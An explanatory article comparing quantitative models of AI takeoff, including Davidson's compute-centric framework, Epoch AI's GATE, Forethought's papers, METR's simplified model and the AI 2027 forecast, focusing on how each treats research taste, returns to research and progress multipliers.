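# Research taste and idea quality in models of AI takeoff

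## Takeoff models, research taste and the terms they use

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level at research to far beyond human ability. Since 2023, several groups of forecasters have built quantitative models of takeoff, mainly to estimate how long it will last. Their estimates range from a few months to decades. In all of these models, AI systems take over part of the work of improving AI, the improved systems take over more of it, and progress either keeps accelerating or runs into something that slows it down.

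Most of this modelling concerns software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that turn computing power into capable systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues explain that a company can put an improved AI system to work on its own research almost immediately, whereas a better chip needs years of manufacturing and construction first. They also collect evidence that AI is already being used this way. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was lower, rising from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

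Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results, as distinct from skill at carrying out the experiments. The takeoff models of 2023 had no separate variable for it. The forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gave taste a large role, and the group's later AI Futures Model gave it a larger one.

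### The research loop

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, interviewed eight AI researchers about how they work. Their accounts fit a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn more if the easy passages in its training text came first. She writes code to sort the text, trains one small model on the sorted text and one on the unsorted text, and compares them. Then she decides whether to repeat the test on a larger model, change her measure of difficulty, or drop the idea. Epoch AI found that thinking of hypotheses is quick and implementing them is slow, and that the work depends on both.

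A large company runs many such loops at once. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the technical companion to *AI 2027*, sketches a typical month. Several teams each do one small training run a week, with tiny warm-up runs in between to find bugs. Promising ideas get larger tests, and the few that pass go into the company's main model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into experiment selection, which covers thinking of ideas, ranking them and interpreting results, and experiment implementation, which covers coding, running and monitoring. They expect AI to master implementation earlier, because code is plentiful as training material and a computer can check whether a program works, while nobody can quickly check whether an experiment was worth running. This division is crude compared with Epoch AI's map of a frontier company's research, which has six categories and more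 than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. But two skills are easier to fit into a forecaster's equations than sixty tasks.

### Compute, software efficiency and effective compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of computing power, or compute: training compute, which produces an AI company's main models; experiment compute, which is used to test ideas; and inference compute, which runs finished models, including any that work as researchers.

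Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax are 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest of the spending paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. This fits poorly with one detail of Kokotajlo and Lifland's typical month, in which the big training run uses most of the compute. It also means that a shortage of experiment compute would affect one of the largest items in the budget.

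Software efficiency (S) is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took about 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, roughly a 2.5-fold improvement per year.

Effective compute (E) is training compute multiplied by software efficiency (S). Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 1 unit of compute, and S was set at 1. This year it uses 4 units, and better methods have raised S to 3. E is now 12, so the new model is as good as one trained with 12 units using last year's methods. If the developer had bought no extra chips, E would have reached only 3. Models of a software-driven takeoff describe this last case, in which hardware is fixed or nearly fixed and growth in E has to come mainly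 from S.

Several models use E as their single measure of AI capability. This is convenient but somewhat risky, because it counts a threefold saving from a better algorithm as identical to a threefold larger cluster, at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite measurements by Gundlach and colleagues in which training algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, so the value of an idea may depend on the size of the model that uses it.

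### The standard equation

Nearly all the models take their core from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described how research produces technology when ideas get harder to find. Applied to AI software, his equation makes the growth rate of software efficiency equal to research effort, discounted by how far software has already come:

growth rate of S = research effort × S^(−β)

A larger difficulty exponent β means steeper diminishing returns to research effort. If β is 0.5, then once software is four times as efficient, a given amount of effort produces half the growth rate it did before. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the fishing-out effect. Jones's full version also puts an exponent λ, no greater than 1, on research effort, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. With λ set to 1, the equation reduces to the one above.

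Forecasters often prefer to quote the returns to research (r), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. It follows from the same equation. Multiplying both sides by S^β leaves research effort alone on the right and the rate of change of S^β/β on the left. Integrating over time then shows that S^β grows in proportion to cumulative research effort, so S grows as cumulative effort to the power 1/β, and r = 1/β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does the same integration for a more general version of the equation.

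If β = 0.5, then r = 2, and each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency twice, to four times its previous level. A company that has put 1,000 researcher-years into its software needs another 1,000 for a fourfold gain, which takes a staff of 500 two years. The next fourfold gain needs 2,000 more researcher-years, which takes the same staff four years. With a constant human staff, progress slows even though r is well above 1.

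If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, and efficiency gains carry over to running the AI researchers, then software that is four times as efficient supports four times as many of them. With r = 2, the next fourfold gain needs only twice as much work, so it takes half as long as the one before. With β = 2, and so r = 0.5, doubling software efficiency requires four times the cumulative effort while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the same threshold, but adds that returns worsen as software nears its physical limits. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, and warn that the uncertainty is large.

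Ord uses r for a different quantity than usual, 1 + λ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, his r is 1.5, while the usual r is 2. Both definitions put the threshold at 1, but their values are not interchangeable.

### Why taste matters once coding is cheap

Under Amdahl's law, the steps in a process that are not sped up limit the gain from speeding up the others. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, five for coding and five for waiting on runs and thinking about the results, and AI makes the coding 100 times faster. The cycle now takes 5.05 days, so research goes about twice as fast. Even instant coding could not make it more than twice as fast.

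Real teams would also adapt the rest of the cycle. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that with abundant coding labour, a company could concentrate its chips on its best project, run smaller experiments and stop failing ones early. Even so, they guess that coding 100 times faster would speed up software progress only about fivefold.

Modellers represent the constraint with experiment throughput (X), the amount of experimentation done per unit of time, which depends on both coding labour and experiment compute. For example, if a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month but its engineers can write the code for only 60, automating the coding raises X from 60 to 100. Adding more AI coders won't raise X further unless the company gets more compute or finds a way to run experiments that use less compute.

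The company can still get more value from each experiment. If one in twenty of those 100 experiments leads to a real improvement, the company gets five improvements a month. If better judgment raises the rate to one in five, it gets twenty from the same chips. The taste multiplier measures how much more progress a researcher or an AI gets from the same number of experiments than a median researcher at a leading AI company, who counts as 1. In the AI Futures Model, research effort is taste times experiment throughput. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued in 2025 that unless experiment selection improves, hardware shortages and waiting times bring sharply diminishing returns.

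Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on the compute bottleneck mixed, because nobody outside the companies knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they don't have to, X can rise further and progress depends less on taste.

The taste exponent (m) measures how quickly AI research taste improves with general capability, as the number of doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute. Suppose software efficiency (S) doubles while coding labour and all compute stay fixed. Ideas become harder to find, which divides the growth rate of S by 2^β, but the better AI also chooses better experiments, which multiplies it by 2^m. When m exceeds β, each doubling of S takes less time than the last through improved taste alone. Forecasters call this a taste-only singularity, after the mathematical term for a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord is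 not sure that anyone in the field expects reality to follow the curve that far.

The forecasts also use a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software improves with AI's help than it would with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much software progress in one week as it otherwise would in five. The multiplier covers only software, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of current AI progress comes from growing training compute, so a high multiplier speeds up AI progress overall by roughly half as much.

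The other terms are milestones. *AI 2027* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best human coder. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5 percent of its compute. The AI Futures Model replaces this with the Automated Coder, which need only match the output of the whole human coding staff working without AI. That bar is much lower, so a date forecast for one milestone doesn't apply to the other. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) matches the best human AI researchers at the whole job, including research taste, and can replace them.

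Multiplying taste by throughput assumes that more experiments can make up for worse taste. Tadepalli objects to models that add up all research as a single quantity, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A separate variable for taste answers only part of that objection, since a company with a taste multiplier of 1 and four times the experiments still progresses exactly as fast as one with a multiplier of 4. That may be about right for tuning an existing method, but it is less plausible when progress depends on a new idea that nobody at the first company would have thought to test.

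### Choosing a problem and choosing the next experiment

The definition of taste covers both choosing the next experiment and choosing which problem to work on. Researchers choose experiments many times a week, within a project whose aim is settled, and usually get the result in days. They rarely choose a new problem, and it may take months or years to find out whether the choice was good.

AI seems better at choosing the next step in a research session than at choosing which problems to pursue. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a newsletter issue of June 2026, Anthropic gave its models transcripts of research sessions up to the point where a human had made a mistake, and asked them what to do next. In 64 percent of cases, Mythos, one of its Claude models, picked a better step than the human had. The test favours the model because the human choice was always a mistake, so the result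 does not show that Mythos usually chooses better than researchers do. The newsletter also rates the models as clearly below humans at deciding which problems to pursue.

The unevenness may come from differences in feedback. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training tasks that would teach taste directly, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or naming the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months using only older knowledge. They concede that reliable answers to such tasks are hard to get. An experiment at least produces a measurable result within a week, but the worth of a research direction can't be measured that way, and a company can collect few examples to train on.

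Problem choice also matters for breakthroughs, or paradigm shifts, which are rare ideas that open a new line of improvement, such as training models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers. Incremental ideas, such as removing duplicated passages from training text, improve an existing method. If most progress comes from incremental ideas, an AI that is good at picking the next experiment could achieve a great deal without ever choosing a problem well.

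Some forecasters think powerful AI will arrive even if superhuman research taste does not appear as soon as faster forecasts predict. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), current trends in compute and algorithms are enough to produce extremely capable systems. Models disagree about the speed of takeoff, largely because their builders disagree about whether the quality of ideas is a skill that AI will scale up like any other or a limit on how far its research can accelerate.

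## Models in which idea quality has no variable of its own

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how many years would separate AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, from AI that could automate all of them. Later modellers have borrowed heavily from the report. Davidson treated every improvement in algorithms as a saving of training compute. He assumed that some enormous amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020, and that research only reduces that amount, so the value of an idea is the compute it saves.

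### Davidson: research as a set of tasks

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2. He guessed that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20 percent of tasks to all of them, an increase of nearly 100,000 times. Comparing brain size with IQ gave an estimate closer to 100 times.

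As AI crosses this distance, it takes over a growing share of tasks, in research as well as in the wider economy. Suppose it can do half the tasks in software research. Human researchers then concentrate on the other half, which gets twice as many people, and research output doubles. AI workers are also cheap to copy, so the automated half soon gets far more labour than people gave it. Davidson guesses that this could raise output by up to another factor of four before the human half limits further gains. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, which is between 4 and 64 for three quarters of the tasks.

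Software research also needs physical compute for experiments, which neither people nor AI can replace, so a shortage of chips can hold it back. The model uses the combined input as research effort in the standard equation. Davidson fitted that equation to past spending and progress and found about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative spending on software research. He calls the spending estimate shaky.

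In his best-guess simulation, takeoff lasts about 12 years if only human investment grows, and about 5 years if AI automates part of the work. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. Among those that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff was 3 years, and 80 percent fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

In this model, more capable AI does a larger share of the tasks, and better software lets a company run more copies of the AI. Choosing which experiment to run is presumably one of the tasks. Once AI can do it as well as a person, the model counts a thousand copies choosing experiments as a thousand times as much choosing, and has no term for how well they choose.

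Davidson acknowledges that the framework assumes developers reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up current methods, without a new algorithmic paradigm. He gave about a 6 percent chance to a sudden jump near the human level worth more than ten years of ordinary progress. Partly for that reason, his personal 80 percent range, 0.3 to 20 years, was wider than the simulated one.

### GATE: research as spending

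Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) covers the whole world economy. AI automates a growing share of everyone's work, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and more research. Unlike Davidson, Epoch AI does not divide research into tasks. The input is money:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(−0.32) × (annual research spending)^0.14

With these default values, doubling the research budget speeds up software progress by about 10 percent, and each doubling of software efficiency slows it by about 20 percent. A further term stops progress at a maximum level of efficiency. Epoch AI derived the 0.32 from earlier estimates that software efficiency doubles about 1.25 times per doubling of research labour. The return on money is much lower, about 0.44 (0.14 divided by 0.32), because Epoch AI assumes that labour input rises far more slowly than the budget.

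In both GATE and Davidson's model, a better idea is equivalent to an extra hour of labour. If two companies each spend $1 billion a year on software research, their software improves equally fast in GATE, even if half the ideas tested at one company work out and only a tenth do at the other. To make the first company's software improve faster, a user would have to give it a larger budget or a larger constant in GATE, or more researchers in Davidson's model.

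Epoch AI lists a related limitation of the model. Some techniques reduce the compute an AI system needs for tasks it can already do, whereas a new architecture may make new tasks possible while saving little compute. *GATE* treats both as gains in effective compute. Epoch AI judged it infeasible to model them separately because nobody yet understands how the two kinds of progress relate.

Epoch AI reports that in its simulations the world economy can consistently reach enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The model assumes, however, that any task can be automated with enough compute and innovation. Epoch AI warns that the results depend on such assumptions and are not its own forecast.

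### Where the diminishing returns come from

The exponent on S in these equations comes from Jones's 1995 model of economic growth, which was built to explain why growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. If the number of researchers alone set the growth rate, growth should have sped up enormously. In Jones's model, each advance makes the next one harder. Growth then stays constant only if research effort × S^(−β) stays constant, so effort has to grow β times as fast as technology. Dividing the historical growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it therefore gives an estimate of the returns to research, 1/β, or r.

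In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues look for this pattern in particular industries, products and firms. They write growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, and find that the number of researchers is rising substantially while their productivity falls sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

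Research productivity here is growth divided by the number of researchers. It falls if the remaining ideas are harder to find, which is how Bloom and colleagues interpret the decline, but it would also fall if a larger research force chose its projects less well. A β estimated from such data reflects both the difficulty of the problems and the researchers' judgment. This hardly matters for forecasting human research, provided that judgment keeps following its old trend, but it matters much more for forecasts in which AI replaces the researchers.

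### When software progress can feed itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same chips run two researchers. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each requires only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Continued indefinitely, this second series adds up to 8 months, when efficiency in the toy model becomes infinite.

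By the definition of r, each doubling of software multiplies the effort needed for the next one by 2^(1/r). The workforce also doubles, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. Doublings therefore get faster exactly when r is above 1. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, r is about 0.63, and if it takes 1.5 times as many, r is about 1.7.

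Progress can be fast even below the threshold. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold within a year.

To estimate r, Forethought relies mostly on work by Epoch AI that compares gains in efficiency with the number of researchers in a field. The central estimate for training image-recognition systems is 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures leave out most gains made after the main training run and most new capabilities. After allowing for both, Forethought's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

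Forethought acknowledges that using researcher headcount to measure effort is one weak point of the estimate, because the average quality of researchers may have changed. If the field took in weaker researchers as it grew, effort grew more slowly than headcount, and r is higher than estimated. If AI's rising prestige drew in stronger researchers, effort grew faster than headcount, and r is lower than estimated.

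The growth of compute is a more serious problem. During the period these estimates cover, researchers had ever more chips for experiments, so some of the progress credited to them may be due to the hardware. They could also look for algorithms that work only at scales nobody had reached before, and with fixed hardware they would run out of such algorithms to find. But better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. With hardware held constant, Forethought lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2, which spans the threshold.

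### How fast and how far

Forethought's follow-up paper of August 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turns the condition into a forecast. It begins when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and holds compute constant from then on. The simulations vary four quantities:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
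|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace per doubling of parallel AI workers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate a probability of about 60 percent that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in one year, and about 20 percent that ten years of progress would. They trust these numbers to one significant figure at most.

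The initial speed-up accounts for most of the result. At the median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. The returns also worsen steadily as software improves, so r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limits. The paper attributes half of ordinary AI progress to software, so a year of software progress at eight times the usual pace equals about four years of ordinary AI progress.

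One of the paper's methods estimates the initial speed-up from the number of workers and how fast they think. Having 30 times as many workers speeds up progress 2.8-fold, after an allowance for duplicated work. Having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold, for a combined factor of 15. The method has no factor for better judgment because it assumes that each AI is exactly as capable as the person it replaces.

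Judgment does enter the paper, but inside r. Davidson and Houlden reach their median for r in steps:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Gains after the main training run, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new hardware scales to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

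Forethought doubles r from 1.4 to 2.8 to include gains in AI capability, which it converts into an equivalent number of extra copies. A gain that speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies counts as one doubling of software. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a conversion factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5, and the paper uses 2. Without this factor, the remaining steps give an r of about 0.6, and software progress slows down from the start. The median forecast of acceleration therefore depends on a rough estimate of how many extra researchers smarter researchers are worth.

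Davidson and Houlden say that their model extrapolates smooth trends and leaves out radical paradigm shifts. They expect progress, averaged over a year, to stay below 30 times its recent rate unless such a shift occurs.

### METR's eight-parameter model

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a much smaller model in February 2026. Thomas Kwa built it in about 15 hours as a simplification of the AI Futures Model, using 8 parameters where the original has 33. Its core is the standard equation with research effort written out:

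growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so at 99 percent automation each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human labour as it would without AI. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100 percent but never reaching it. Kwa assumes that f was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026.

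The median simulation passes 99 percent automation of AI research in late 2032, or in mid-2032 according to another passage of the note. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact date. By 2035, research output is between 300 and 3,000 times its starting level.

Growing compute accounts for much of this. With α at about 0.2 and ζ at about 0.7, near the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 50 to 99 percent automation multiplies research output by about 2.2. One year of 2.6-fold compute growth, the rate he assumes until 2029, multiplies it by about 1.9. The forecast is more sensitive to β and to how quickly gains in capability turn into automation, but raising β to 0.9 delays the median only to 2034.

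Kwa's model doesn't separate research taste from engineering. He sees early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already requires, and he leaves out superhuman taste, which comes later. Because of this omission, he says, the model can forecast when AI will automate research but not how fast progress will be afterwards. If superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient, takeoff could be faster than the model implies. In the AI Futures Model as METR described it in February, superhuman taste helps produce superintelligence by about mid-2031, before Kwa's median simulation reaches 99 percent automation.

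### What is gained and lost without taste

Leaving taste out removes about six of the AI Futures Model's parameters, but it is harder to judge how much this improves robustness. Kwa's main complaint about the larger model concerns a different parameter, which a model could drop while still including taste. That parameter sets whether the length of the tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and changing it alone can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

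The better argument for omitting taste is that forecasters have historical data on the other inputs but no comparable record of how well researchers chose their experiments. They can count researchers, add up budgets and measure how much compute an algorithm saves, and then check whether the equation fits. As long as people do the research and their judgment changes slowly, an equation fitted to headcounts will already include the effect of that judgment.

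Omitting idea quality matters more once AI workers become plentiful and chips do not. In the Forethought equation, labour and compute contribute equally to research input, so doubling that input with extra workers alone takes four times as many of them. A researcher who gets twice as much out of every experiment has the same effect without any extra workers. Better judgment can still be expressed as an equivalent increase in labour here, but the size of that increase depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute. If it substitutes poorly, even an unlimited number of extra workers might not match better judgment.

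The models also rule out a singularity driven by research taste alone. With a fixed number of workers and fixed compute, research effort in the standard equation is constant, so progress slows for any β above 0.

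## AI 2027: taste as a multiplier estimated from surveys

In the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, better research taste speeds up research directly instead of counting as extra workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one AI milestone to the next, then divided that time by their estimate of how many times faster AI would make the work. They did not fit an equation to past headcounts and budgets. Research taste mostly affects the estimated speed-up, and the evidence on taste comes from a few small surveys of AI researchers.

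The AI 2027 takeoff forecast begins with the arrival of the superhuman coder, which it places in March 2027 to match the scenario, and holds computing hardware fixed from then on.

### Four milestones

The first two milestones are the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The third is the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which Kokotajlo and Lifland define by the spread of ability inside a leading AI company. An SIAR is twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median, measured in doublings of the value of their work. If the best researcher is worth four median researchers, which is two doublings, an SIAR is four doublings above the best and worth 64 median researchers. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends the idea to every cognitive task and compares the AI with a whole profession instead of one company's staff.

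| Milestone | Median date | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | July 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | April 2028 | 2,000 | |

Human-only years are the time the company's human staff would need to make the jump on the same chips and without AI help. The gap between SAR and SIAR is 19 human-only years, and the multiplier climbs from 25 to 250 as the company crosses it. If the multiplier rises by the same proportion over each equal share of the gap, the jump takes 19/25 × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10, or 0.3 years, which matches the simulation. At a constant 25 times human speed, it would take about nine months. The same calculation gives 0.16 years for the 95-year gap. In this way,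 118 years of human research take roughly one year.

The 80 percent intervals are very wide. The interval for the 19 years runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and the one for the 95 years runs from 2.4 to a million, although Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high. Their interval for the arrival of ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Three professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch expected the step from SAR to SIAR to take a year, compared with 0.3 years in the simulation.

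Dividing the human-only years by the multiplier is valid only if both refer to the same stage of research. Lifland made this point in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview. A tenfold multiplier means ten times the speed of humans facing the same remaining problems, which may be much harder than today's. The companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive did not account for this, so it overstated how much AI would speed up progress. The takeoff forecast avoids the mistake because its estimates of human-only years already account for the growing difficulty. Lifland still called those estimates the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone for them.

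### From coder to researcher: the first four years

For the step from superhuman coder to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four cases.

In the first scenario, with a weight of 15 percent, the superhuman coder is already an SAR or very nearly one, because coding and research skills are so similar that an AI that gains one also gains the other, so the gap is zero. In the second, with a weight of 25 percent, the AI lacks some research skills but can learn them in new training environments that need no more compute than the old ones and would take people about two years to build. In the third, with a weight of 30 percent, such training needs much more compute, for instance because the AI has to practise running large research projects from start to finish. People would then need around five years to make training efficient enough.

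The remaining 30 percent covers the case in which reaching an SAR is a scientific problem that better engineering of existing methods won't solve. A scientist has to learn quickly from little data, which a research engineer may not need to do. If that ability depends on the AI's architecture and learning algorithm, someone has to invent new ones. Research is also hard to grade, which might require new training methods. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that people would need 2 to 15 years to overcome these barriers, with a median of about five. They argue that such barriers have usually been overcome within years, and cite game-playing AI, which went from AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero in well under a decade.

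AI 2027 approximates the last three cases with a single distribution that has a median of four years. It therefore treats the scientific case like the engineering ones, and a five-year scientific gap takes about half a year as the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. That is questionable, because the multiplier of 5 comes from an analysis of what fast coding does for an ordinary research programme. Easier coding may not help a team that lacks the right idea find it five times sooner. The assumption that a superhuman coder exists by March 2027 somewhat supports this treatment, since, according to AI 2027, most barriers serious enough to block an SAR would have blocked the coder too.

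### Where the 19 years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a formula for diminishing returns for the gap between SAR and SIAR. They assume that the value of researchers' work within a company follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the value of the AI's work by a fixed amount.

Suppose that the field has put in 10 years of research, measured in years at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matches the company's median researcher. People would need 5 more to get from there to an SAR. Cumulative effort has then grown from 10 to 15, which is 1.5-fold, or about 0.6 doublings. An SIAR is by definition twice as far above the SAR as the SAR is above the median researcher, so it takes twice as many doublings, and effort must grow by 1.5 × 1.5. The human-only time is

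15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the climb from median researcher to SAR takes 5 years. If it takes 10 years, effort doubles from 10 to 20, and the gap from SAR to SIAR is 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years. If it takes one year, that gap is 2.3 years. For the step from SIAR to ASI, AI 2027 reuses the formula with about one and a half further jumps of the same size. This gives roughly 80 years at the central values and 95 in the full simulation.

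Kokotajlo and Lifland also derive a value of r from these numbers. They estimate that 0.6 doublings of effort produce a fivefold gain in research speed, which is 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4. If the same gain takes a full doubling of effort, r is 2.3. They compare these figures with Davidson's estimates of 2 and, more recently, 1.2. But their r counts doublings in the value of the AI's labour per doubling of cumulative effort, whereas the usual r counts doublings of software efficiency.

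The different definitions reflect a disagreement about the value of better algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland would ask both how much less compute a new method needs to match an old system and how much more the old method would need to match the new system. They suspect the second amount is enormous for some abilities. For example, they say the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs. Davidson allows for such gains by doubling r, but that allowance seems too small to them. They call this a matter of intuition and offer no measurement.

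### Three ways to estimate a multiplier of 25

The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 includes almost no contribution from research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied guesses about the gains that abundant coding labor allows. A company could move all its chips to one urgent project at a time, for a gain of 1.5 to 3 times. Smaller experiments and less waste might each give a gain of 1.2 to 2 times, and more elaborate experiments 1.1 to 1.5 times. They lowered the estimate slightly because identical AIs share blind spots. The product was 5.8, which they rounded down to 5, noting that they had left out any help the AI might give with choosing experiments.

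An SAR can choose experiments as well as the best human. To estimate what that adds, Kokotajlo and Lifland first extended the same list. Two of the new factors concern taste directly. Having so many researchers think about each decision gives a gain of 2 to 8 times, and having each of them think better gives a gain of 1.5 to 5 times. The midpoints of these two factors multiply to about 11. With the remaining factors and the original 5, the whole list multiplied to 417, with a 90 percent interval from 130 to 1,900. Kokotajlo and Lifland set this result aside because it felt too high to them. It may be too high, but they kept the superhuman coder's multiplier, which comes from the same kind of list.

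Kokotajlo and Lifland based their preferred estimate on a poll about how much a loss of compute slows research. They needed this because if everyone at the company thought 30 times faster on the same chips, each would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. Six AI safety researchers answered the informal poll on Slack, and the median expected to work at 0.6 times their current speed with a tenth of their compute. The answers ranged from 0.2 to 1. In a Twitter poll of 185 people, the typical respondent expected ten times the compute to speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers at the frontier depend on compute more than either group, so they lowered the 0.6 to 0.4.

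A thirtyfold cut is about one and a half tenfold cuts, so speed falls to 0.4 raised to the power log₁₀ 30, or 1.48. AI 2027 gives the result as 22 percent, and 30 × 0.22 is roughly 7. The formula actually yields 26 percent and a multiplier of nearly 8, but this error matters much less than the change from 0.6, the poll's median, to 0.4. With 0.6, the multiplier would have been 14. Lifland would have raised the 7 to 10 because AI systems don't sleep, while Kokotajlo preferred to leave it at 7.

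AI 2027 then multiplies by 3 because there are also 30 times as many workers. This factor came from brainstorming, and part of it is research taste, though it isn't labeled that way. The extra workers would spend more time designing each experiment and deciding what to try next, and they would stop runs as soon as they had learned enough.

AI 2027 then multiplies by 2.5 to bring everyone up to the level of the best researcher. Taste enters most directly in this factor, together with engineering skill. The estimate comes from a small survey in which the median respondent thought a company of its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as a company of its median ones. A real company already has a mixture of both, so AI 2027 uses the square root, 2.5. The last factor is a penalty for lack of diversity, between about 0.25 and 0.95, which AI 2027 calls a wild guess. Multiplying 7, 3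 and 2.5 gives about 53, and the penalty halves that to 26, with a 90 percent interval from 8 to 139.

The other estimate uses interviews reported in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, its interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their estimates of AI progress under these conditions ranged from three years' worth in two years to 60 years' worth in three. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarised the answers as a fivefold speed-up, doubled it because only about half of AI progress comes from software, multiplied by the same 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best, and arrived at 24.

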